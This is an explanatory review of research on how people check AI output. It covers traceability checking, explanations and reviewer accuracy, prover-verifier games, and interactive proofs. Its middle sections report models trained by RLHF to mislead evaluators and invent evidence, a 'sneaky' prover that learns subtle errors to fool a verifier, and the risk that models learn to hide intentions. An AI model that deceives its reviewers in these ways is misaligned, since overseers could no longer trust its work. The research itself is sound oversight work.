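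In one paper, the checker certified an entropy of 0.8749 because it matched a stored value of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The checker did not certify it because the best match was a configuration setting. The human labels matched the checker's decisions in both cases.

The researchers fixed the certification rule before they labelled any numbers. Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable, including 27 of 29 in papers set aside for a final test. The checker certified 23% of the numbers in those papers, after correction for the sampling.

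### What to do with the other 77%

Most of the numbers that the checker did not certify were still traceable (19 of 31 in the final test, or 57% after correction). The checker missed some because a sentence reported several numbers at once, which reduced the overlap in words, and others because the files contained many similar results with similar labels.

At these rates, the checker would certify about 23 numbers in a paper with 100 and leave 77, of which about 44 are traceable and 33 are not. Someone who treated all 77 as false would reject the 44 traceable numbers along with the 33 untraceable ones. A person should review the uncertified numbers, and can start from the closest matches that the checker found.

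A language model can help to sort the uncertified numbers. Given the same evidence as the human labellers, Claude Opus 5.5 recognised 97% of the traceable numbers that the researchers had not used to tune any method. But across the whole sample it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted 7. When it called an uncertified number traceable, it was right 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to decide which numbers a person should check first, but not to replace the person's check.

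The checker certified 63% and 76% of the numbers from OpenAI's two agents, but only 8–17% of those from each of the other seven. It finished only four of the papers for the agent with the 76% rate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest developers could avoid most misattributions by having agents insert numbers directly from labelled result files instead of retyping them. The study covers one benchmark, and members of the research team provided its labels, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

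### Accurate citations in a misleading report

A quotation can be exact and still misrepresent its source, for example by omitting a sentence that limits a finding to one group of patients. Hirsch and colleagues checked for this and found that the full document did not support 4% of the snippets extracted by one system and 6% of those extracted by another. Reading the text around a quotation is the simplest protection, though it takes some of the time that quoting was meant to save.

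Evidence that the report leaves out is harder to notice, because there is no citation to check. In the Google health answers, missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points lost and stated errors for 11%. *DeepTRACE* (2025) measures one kind of omission. It counts the cases where a source supports a statement, and calculates the share in which the answer cites that source for that statement. In its example, the answer cites 4 of 10. But this measure only counts sources that support the statements. If a report cites three favourable studies and omits four unfavourable ones, every claim in it may pass a check against its cited sources, and the reader will discover the omitted studies only by searching independently.

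Claim-by-claim checks can also reject sound conclusions. A report's claim that "most trials found a benefit" may be right though no single trial can show it. The TREC assessors judged only the first document cited for each sentence, so a claim that needed two documents could be rated as partially supported at best. To trace the claim about trials, a reader needs a list of the trials, the result of each and the rule for including them. The reader can then check each result against its source and recount the total, but someone still has to judge whether the rule left out trials that should have counted.

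## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

AI systems usually present an answer with a justification, a reasoning trace, a summary of the trace or links. Any of these could help a reader notice that the answer is wrong, but could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

An explanation helps if it raises acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. Overall accuracy can hide whether it does. Suppose a system is right on a share $r$ of questions, and a reviewer accepts a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. The share of answers that the reviewer judges correctly is

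$$J = ra + (1-r)(1-b).$$

Suppose an explanation only makes the reviewer more willing to accept answers, raising both $a$ and $b$ by 10 percentage points. $J$ then rises by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points if the system is right 80% of the time, but falls by 4 points if it is right 30% of the time. The gap between $a$ and $b$ doesn't change, so it is a better guide than $J$ to whether the reviewer can tell right answers from wrong ones.

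### Persuasion or verification

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. They pointed out that explanations had improved decisions in earlier experiments only where the AI alone did better than both the people and the best human-AI team. There, anything that makes people follow the AI more often will improve their results. They therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants, on three sets of problems. People with the AI's advice did better than either the people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement.

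Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, got a more favourable result by considering how much effort it takes to do a task and to check an explanation. In their maze experiments, explanations reduced overreliance without any extra measure to force people to think.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. This account fits both results. Suppose an AI is asked whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. If it only answers "yes", a person has to solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If it also draws the route, the person can follow it and check that it crosses no walls. The drawing is less useful if it fails this check, because the maze may still have a different route that works.

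Many explanations don't help the reader check the program's answer. A program that rates a product review as positive may highlight the words that influenced it most. The highlights reveal something about how the program works, but the reader still has to judge the review. Fok and Weld therefore consider whether an explanation accurately reflects the program's workings largely irrelevant to deciding whether to accept its answer. Highlighting can help with a factual question if the highlighted sentence contains the answer and comes from a trusted source.

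Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five where it did, including the mazes, people and AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already known, and it is not always obvious which explanations count as checkable. They counted written reasons as checkable for answers to trivia questions but not for answers to logic problems. They acknowledge that whether an explanation can be checked also depends on the reader. Doing better together than either the person or the AI alone is also a stricter standard than widening the gap between $a$ and $b$.

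### Exam problems that readers could not solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested explanations on people who mostly could not verify the answers. They recruited high-school graduates online and gave each one eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from JEE Advanced, a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek-R1, and half were right. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement, on top of a $3 fee.

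There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
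| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is right. They think only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

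The paper's figures don't support this conclusion about traces. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. Another table in the paper gives slightly different rates. Since half of the answers were right, a reader can calculate the share of wrong answers accepted from that table as $b = 1 + a - 2J$, which is about 53% with the answer alone, 55% with the trace and 47% with the two-sided arguments. On either set of figures, the trace widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers about as much as the two-sided arguments did.

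The paper also measures false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% with the answer alone and 41.9% with the trace. Yet according to the introduction, traces significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation.

Explanations may well have helped these readers a little, but the sample is too small to show which kind helped most. Each group made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. Even if all of these were independent, the margin of error would be about 14 points for the 7-point fall in wrong answers accepted with two-sided arguments, and about 13 points for the 15-point rise in right answers accepted with the trace. The real margins are probably wider, because each person made eight judgements and four of the problems were the same for everyone. The main results come without significance tests.

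Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5% of the traces, although the model that wrote the arguments had no part in producing the answers. Feeling that an explanation helped is evidently a poor sign that it describes how the AI reached its answer.

Readers judged answers more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful. They accepted 36% of those answers and judged 67% correctly. When they found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% and judged 56% correctly. According to the reported figures, about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of the others. The traces may therefore have contained some information about whether the answer was right, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

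### Arguments against, and notes on every option

Two-sided arguments are still appealing because people who saw them accepted wrong answers least often. But an example in the paper suggests a weakness, which is that a model can list possible mistakes for any answer, right or wrong. R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes that somebody might have made, such as treating an even function as odd.

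If such objections make readers more sceptical of everything, they are useful when the AI is often wrong and harmful when it is usually right. If the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same but the AI was right 90% of the time, readers would judge 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided arguments. Someone who accepted every answer would judge 90% correctly, but would also accept every error. The acceptance rates would probably change as readers got used to a better system, so these figures only illustrate the trade-off.

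Explanations helped much more in a study of logic problems. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 students ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. The students were split into four groups of 20, and each student chose their own answers after seeing ChatGPT-5's.

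| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The students who saw the AI's explanations followed it more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which scored 60%, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

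This may be largely because of how the researchers obtained the explanations. They asked ChatGPT-5 to write a sentence or two about each answer option and how it related to the argument in the question. The explanations were closer to a set of notes on the problem than a case for one answer, so students could compare the options themselves.

Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In a study of 100 students, accuracy was 24.6% without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. Adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities to the AI's answer made no statistically detectable difference compared with showing the answer alone. In another study, 27 students saw the answer first and the explanation afterwards. The explanation raised their confidence slightly, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy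 stayed at about 49%.

The researchers suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. That is plausible, but the puzzle studies also used weaker models, and the prompt for the written explanations asked only for the logic behind the best choice. The LSAT result needs repeating with more people. Corrected errors were 38 of 80 in the AI-explanation group and 22 of 80 in the answer-only group. The article also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, so one set may be a copying mistake.

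### Passages in place of arguments

An AI can also show the reader the evidence without an argument. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in a task that many offices now have, checking facts that an AI has extracted from documents. They asked 162 people, recruited online, to check 15 answers about three articles on wildlife conservation, such as the location of a study or its main finding. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had used a model to write plausible false ones.

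One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and the third saw a model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate. The paper reports overall acceptance and accuracy, which can be used to derive the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. If $A$ is the share of all answers accepted, then $A = 0.7a + 0.3b$, and combining this with the formula for $J$ gives $b = (A - J + 0.3)/0.6$.

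| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 85.7% | 46 |
| Three passages | 84% | 19% | 83.1% | 33 |
| Model's explanation | 98% | 60% | 80.8% | 25 |

People who read the explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as those with the article, but because most of the answers were right, overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups. The explanation may just have made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Those with the full article already accepted 91% of the right answers, so a greater willingness to accept could have a large effect only on the wrong ones.

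The experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage in two ways. Participants in that group could not open the article, so they had to rely on the model's account of it. The researchers had also told the model to justify the answer, while telling participants that a different AI would "check" it. A model that looked for errors might have been more useful. The passages also had a drawback, since people who saw them rejected more right answers than those with the article. In an exploratory analysis, differences were larger for lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, than for simple facts like a location.

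Links to sources seem to have a similar but smaller benefit. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and gave them answers from a fictional AI. They varied whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, clickable sources or both. Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

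*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), attributes the contrast to the effort that checking takes. Sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. The review also notes that nearly all the studies it covers measure what people decided, and few measure whether they doubted the answer or tried to check it.

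In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out that Kim's participants clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time, and that Kim's team had vetted the sources for quality. Some participants may have judged an answer by the names of the websites it cited. That would work less well with ordinary AI citations, which often don't support the text they're attached to.

Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach by putting it in the same window as the answer. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's stated certainty and two documents that opened with a click. The AI was wrong on half of the claims. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain. All participants could use the verdict or choose to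 do more research.

This time 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference. But 83% of people without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55–57% of those with one. The explanations seem to have led people to read less without measurably affecting their decisions. These results can't be compared directly with those of Irons and colleagues, because participants who chose more research had not necessarily concluded that the verdict was wrong.

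### Flaws that readers notice and miss

A visibly flawed explanation can also help people doubt a wrong answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. People relied less on those wrong answers than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none at all. Three explanations is a very small sample, and something else about those questions may have made people suspicious. But the finding fits Fok and Weld's account, because a reader can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject.

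In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which flaws readers notice. They built reasoning chains for 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, and inserted one kind of error into some of the chains. Each of 800 online workers read one chain and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

| Reasoning chain | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) |
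|---|---|---|
| No error inserted | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| A necessary step left out | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| A contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| An invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Readers missed most omissions, and leaving out a step barely reduced their agreement with the conclusion. Omissions were also the most common error in reasoning chains that six models had written without interference. A confident tone, with phrases such as "without doubt", lowered readers' odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone.

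These detection rates may be higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers asked directly about errors. Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed with the verdict were less likely to report an error, and they suggest that agreement makes readers less critical. But noticing an error could equally have led people to disagree with the verdict.

### What the reader knows and the AI doesn't

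Even sound reasoning can mislead a reader who has information the AI lacks. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people play hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the other two. The researchers told them the AI could not see this rating.

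Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. For the second set of candidates, their final decision matched the AI's recommendation 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with a short version and 81.7% with a long one. The extra rating raised their accuracy by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 points with the long one.

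Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made people rely less on what they knew. But part of the difference may have arisen because people who saw the reasoning had less room to improve. They followed the AI slightly more with the first candidates, which made them slightly more accurate from the start. The rise in agreement is harder to attribute to another cause, because everyone knew that the AI lacked the most important fact. A reader in this position learns little by looking for mistakes in the reasoning and does better to ask what it leaves out.

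### Choosing what to show

The AI-written explanations that did the most harm, in the study by Irons and colleagues, gave reasons for a single answer and described an article that the reader could not see. Those that helped most, on the LSAT problems, covered every option and concerned a problem that was entirely on the screen. None of these studies varied the two features separately, so it is unclear whether a one-sided explanation would be safe if readers could see the evidence beside it. The results of Warren and colleagues suggest that it might be, at least for readers who open the evidence.

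Until somebody tests this, the cautious choice is to show reviewers who can check the work the relevant passage or calculation first, and any argument after it. Notes on rival answers are worth adding when there are only a few rivals. When reviewers couldn't check the work, as with most of the exam problems, they accepted about half of the wrong answers even with the best explanations. They need a different kind of check or a more expert colleague.

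The participants in all these experiments were online workers or students in short sessions, so specialists or people who have approved similar results for months may respond differently. A team can run its own comparison by mixing known errors into a set of real answers and counting how many of the errors reviewers accept with and without the explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong answers accepted, each group has to judge about 385 wrong answers, nearly four times as many as in the exam study.

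## Can an AI be trained to produce work that people can check?

Reviewers can choose only among the explanations a system gives them, and training largely determines what those explanations look like. A piece of work is *legible* if a reviewer with limited time can check it easily and accurately. Developers mostly train for other things, such as correct final answers and output that people like, and training for either can make the work harder to check.

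### Rewarding the right answer

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths problems. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward, and rewarded the model only for getting the final answer right. The model became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer as it began solving each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

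A grader that checks only the last line of a solution does not reward the model for keeping the earlier lines readable. As training with such a grader went on, people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. The decline was largest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a reviewer is most needed.

### Rewarding approval

Developers can also reward a model for output that people approve of. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate or compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the language model to score well on those predictions. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects the people who check the work.

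In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge it and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

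Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people accepted many more of the wrong outputs.

| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All outputs misjudged, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
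| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

For the programs, approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and misjudgements by 14.4. About as many programs were correct as before, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to incorrect ones.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not trying less hard. But those programs were harder to read, so the evaluators had to rely on their tests, and some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence. It also argued more consistently, whereas the untrained model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending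 the other.

The models were small and are now obsolete, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. The programming reward was only a stand-in for human approval. Wen and colleagues chose it because the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, and it matched the students' verdicts almost as well as the students matched one another.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often. Evaluators' confidence in their verdicts on programs also became better calibrated, which seems to conflict with what Kirchner and colleagues found in maths. The results may differ because tests run the whole program, while the maths grader checked only the final number.

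### A game with a dishonest player

The models in Wen's study could exploit a judge that never changed. Kirchner and colleagues kept retraining the judge, in a *prover-verifier game*. The idea comes from a branch of computer science in which a powerful prover, who may be dishonest, tries to convince a weaker verifier. Here the prover was a large language model, and the verifier was a model trained with about a thousandth as much compute. Both trained on maths problems with known answers, but never on the same problems.

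Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier studies a set of solutions, half of them right, and learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.
2. The prover writes new solutions under instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earns rewards in the helpful role for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that do.
3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training set. Both models then start again from their original state, and the new verifier learns from the tricks that fooled the last one.

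For each problem and role, the prover writes several solutions. If $V$ is the verifier's score for one of them and $\bar{V}$ is the average score, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V - \bar{V} & \text{if } V > \bar{V} \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -(V - \bar{V}) & \text{if } V > \bar{V} \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V \le \bar{V} \end{cases}$$

A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong. For example, if the helpful prover writes four solutions with scores of 1.6, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2, the average score is 0.8. If only the first solution is wrong, the rewards are −0.8, 0.2, −1 and −1, in that order. The last two solutions are correct but get lower rewards than the wrong one because they failed to convince the verifier.

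Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule after trying one that put correctness first, which worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly took on different styles under that rule, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find mistakes.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. An early solution to a problem about selling lemonade rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one, about the cost of painting some rooms, was orderly. It correctly added up the area to 1,150 square feet and divided by the 400 square feet that a gallon of paint covers, but gave the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875. Every later step followed from that number, so the solution called for four gallons when three would do.

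### From a small model to people

Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. Seventy-five people had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and half the solutions were correct. The researchers excluded four people who did no better than chance, which left 15,983 judgements. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later training rounds. By the end, they did about as well as they had on solutions from the model before this training, although the model now solved many more problems.

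The game therefore kept solutions about as legible as they were at the start, when the model had recently trained on maths that included human-written derivations, but did not make them easier to check. It also reduced accuracy, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the model trained this way solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right.

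The result for people matters because no person judged solutions during training. Human judgements are expensive, and Wen's study suggests that models can learn to exploit them. If legibility to a small model reliably carries over to people, developers can train with the small model and use people only to test the result. People checking a system far more capable than themselves would also be in much the same position as the small verifier.

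Results from one easy domain can't show that legibility carries over in general. Most adults can solve grade-school maths problems, and short, orderly arithmetic is probably easier for any reader to follow. A reviewer of a research proof or a medical report may lack the knowledge to check a step, however clearly the model writes it. The method also needs training problems with known answers. It produced poorly legible solutions when the verifier was ten times smaller, and when it was as large as the prover, although better settings might have fixed this.

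The evidence about wrong solutions is weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the rounds went on, as expected from the verifier's difficulties. But this result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

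A study of newer models also suggests that the benefit depends on the subject. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave small models longer and longer portions of reasoning traces from twelve larger open-weight models and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to leave less useful traces (a correlation of −0.39), and the most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for the usefulness of its traces. But Kimi-K2-Thinking had the most useful traces and was also among the most accurate models.

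On maths problems, the small models raised fewer false alarms when they checked traces from models that scored well on this measure. On graduate-level science questions, this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for trace length, probably because the small models lacked the facts needed to check the traces. The study included no human reviewers and did not train any model to be more legible. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that developers could add legibility to the training reward. The three existing reward models they tested barely rewarded it.

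### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overstated how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write solutions people can check, because they had used the same text both to work out the answer and to justify it. They suggested training one model to solve the problem and another to turn its working into a clear justification.

Kim and Lee tried this in February 2026. They trained a *solver* only to get the right answer and then left it unchanged. A *translator* received the problem and the solver's solution, and had to rewrite the solution so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the final answer. In its sneaky role, the translator instead had to argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and the researchers told it the right answer so that it could avoid using that one.

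On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model trained in Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game reached 22.3%. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of the gap. The solver and translator were based on Llama 2, a model from 2023.

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's, and 99.8% did. A translator can achieve this by copying the solver's last line, so the translations were almost certain to keep the solver's accuracy, whether or not they reflected how the solver reached its answer. They observed that the translations became shorter and better structured, but did not test whether people could check them more accurately.

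Such a test matters because the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator had to present those answers too. Kim and Lee note in their proof that in these cases both versions of the translator are trained to make the verifier accept a wrong answer. Their reward penalises a convincing translation of a wrong answer less than an unconvincing one. A direct test would give some reviewers the solver's original solutions and others the translations, and count how many right and wrong answers each group accepts.

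### Losing the solver's route

A translated solution may no longer show how the solver found the answer. If the solver guessed or copied a leaked answer key, the translator might still produce a tidy derivation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that it is tempting to mistake a readable trace for the model's actual reasoning, and a polished translation could make this confusion more likely.

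The translation hides how the solver reached its answer. This matters less than it may seem to a reviewer deciding whether to accept the answer, because a solution, like a reasoning trace, can be a sound argument without accurately recording how the answer was found. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses the term "verifiability without transparency" for cases where a person can check a claim without knowing how the model produced it. But people may need to know how the solver worked for other purposes, such as predicting how it will do on the next problem.

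The solver's original trace may still show that route. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a trace to be legible could make a model better at hiding its intentions. Developers who use a separate translator have less reason to alter the trace, and can keep the original for anyone who later has to investigate how the solver reached an answer.

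## Can checking one step vouch for a long argument?

An argument with a million steps is too long for anyone to read in full, even if every step is clear. In some cases, though, a reviewer can check a tiny part of a result and become almost certain about all of it. One example is a test for matrix multiplication that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s.

### A random test of a billion multiplications

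A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Suppose a program returns matrix $C$ as the product of matrices $A$ and $B$, and each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The ordinary way to check $C$ is to redo the multiplication. Each of the million entries in $C$ takes 1,000 multiplications, a billion in total.

Freivalds' test flips a coin 1,000 times to make a list $r$ of zeros and ones, and checks whether

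$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

If $C$ is right, the two sides are always equal. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only a million multiplications, and the test does it three times, so one round takes about 3 million.

A small case shows how an error can slip through:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}.$$

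The last entry of $C$ should be 50. If the coin flips give $r = (1, 0)$, both sides equal (19, 43) and the check misses the error. If they give (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so the check catches the error. Two of the four possible lists, (0, 1) and (1, 1), expose the error.

A wrong $C$ passes at most half the time, whatever its size. Let $D = AB - C$, so the test passes only when every entry of $Dr$ is 0. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has a nonzero entry $d$ in some column $j$. With every other coin flip fixed, changing the $j$th from 0 to 1 changes the entry of $Dr$ in $d$'s row by $d$, so that entry can be 0 for at most one of the two values.

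A reviewer can repeat the test with new coin flips. After twenty rounds, the chance that a wrong $C$ has passed them all is at most

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

Twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, 6% of the work of recomputing $C$. The same number of multiplications could recompute 60,000 randomly chosen entries, but if only one of the million entries were wrong, those recomputed would include it 6% of the time. Freivalds' test does better because every round combines all the entries, so a single error has a good chance of changing the outcome.

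The guarantee holds however the program produced $C$, even if somebody designed the program to deceive. But the program must not have access to the coin flips before it produces $C$, because it could use them to construct a wrong $C$ that passes. The test also cannot show that $A$ and $B$ were the right matrices to multiply.

### Proofs that the verifier doesn't read in full

In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, developed a general theory of such checks, which inspired prover-verifier games. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier lacks the resources to work out the answer without the prover's help. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) gives the two conditions such a proof must meet. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim almost always convinces the verifier.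 *Soundness* means that no prover, whatever its strategy, has more than a tiny chance of convincing the verifier of a false claim.

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares a conventional proof to a book, which the reader can check but not question. In an interactive proof, the verifier can ask questions that the prover can't predict. Suppose a man who can't tell red from green holds two balls, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man puts them behind his back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty right answers, the man can therefore be nearly certain that the colours differ.

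Adi Shamir proved that every problem in the class PSPACE has an interactive proof, as *State of the Art Report* (2023) recounts. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe this class goes far beyond puzzles such as sudoku, whose solutions are quick to check.

In a *probabilistically checkable proof*, the prover writes the proof in a special, longer form, and the verifier reads a few symbols at random places, without any conversation between them. In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved that any ordinary mathematical proof can be rewritten in this form. The verifier reads the same small number of symbols however long the proof is, and rejects a false claim at least half the time. As with Freivalds' test, repeating the check makes the chance of accepting a false claim tiny.

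The proof has to be rewritten in the special form so that an error anywhere shows up in many places. If one line in an ordinary 10,000-line proof is false, a verifier who reads ten random lines will miss it 99.9% of the time.

Polynomials are the usual tool for this. Take two lists of 1,000 whole numbers between 0 and a million that differ in one place. Comparing the lists at one random place finds the difference once in 1,000 tries. Now use each list as the coefficients of a polynomial,

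$$p(x) = a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 x^2 + \cdots + a_{999} x^{999},$$

and compute its value at a random whole number $x$, keeping only the remainder after division by the prime 1,000,003. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than 999 of the 1,000,003 possible values of $x$. One random comparison therefore finds the difference more than 99.9% of the time.

Relying on a check of one step requires a claim precise enough to encode as mathematics. No comparable encoding exists for a market study or a medical report, where one false sentence can leave all the others unchanged.

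### Letting an opponent choose the step

Even if nobody can spread an error through an argument, an opponent might be able to point to it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to debate in front of a human judge. Both give an answer and take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on it being "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a claim to test in each setting.

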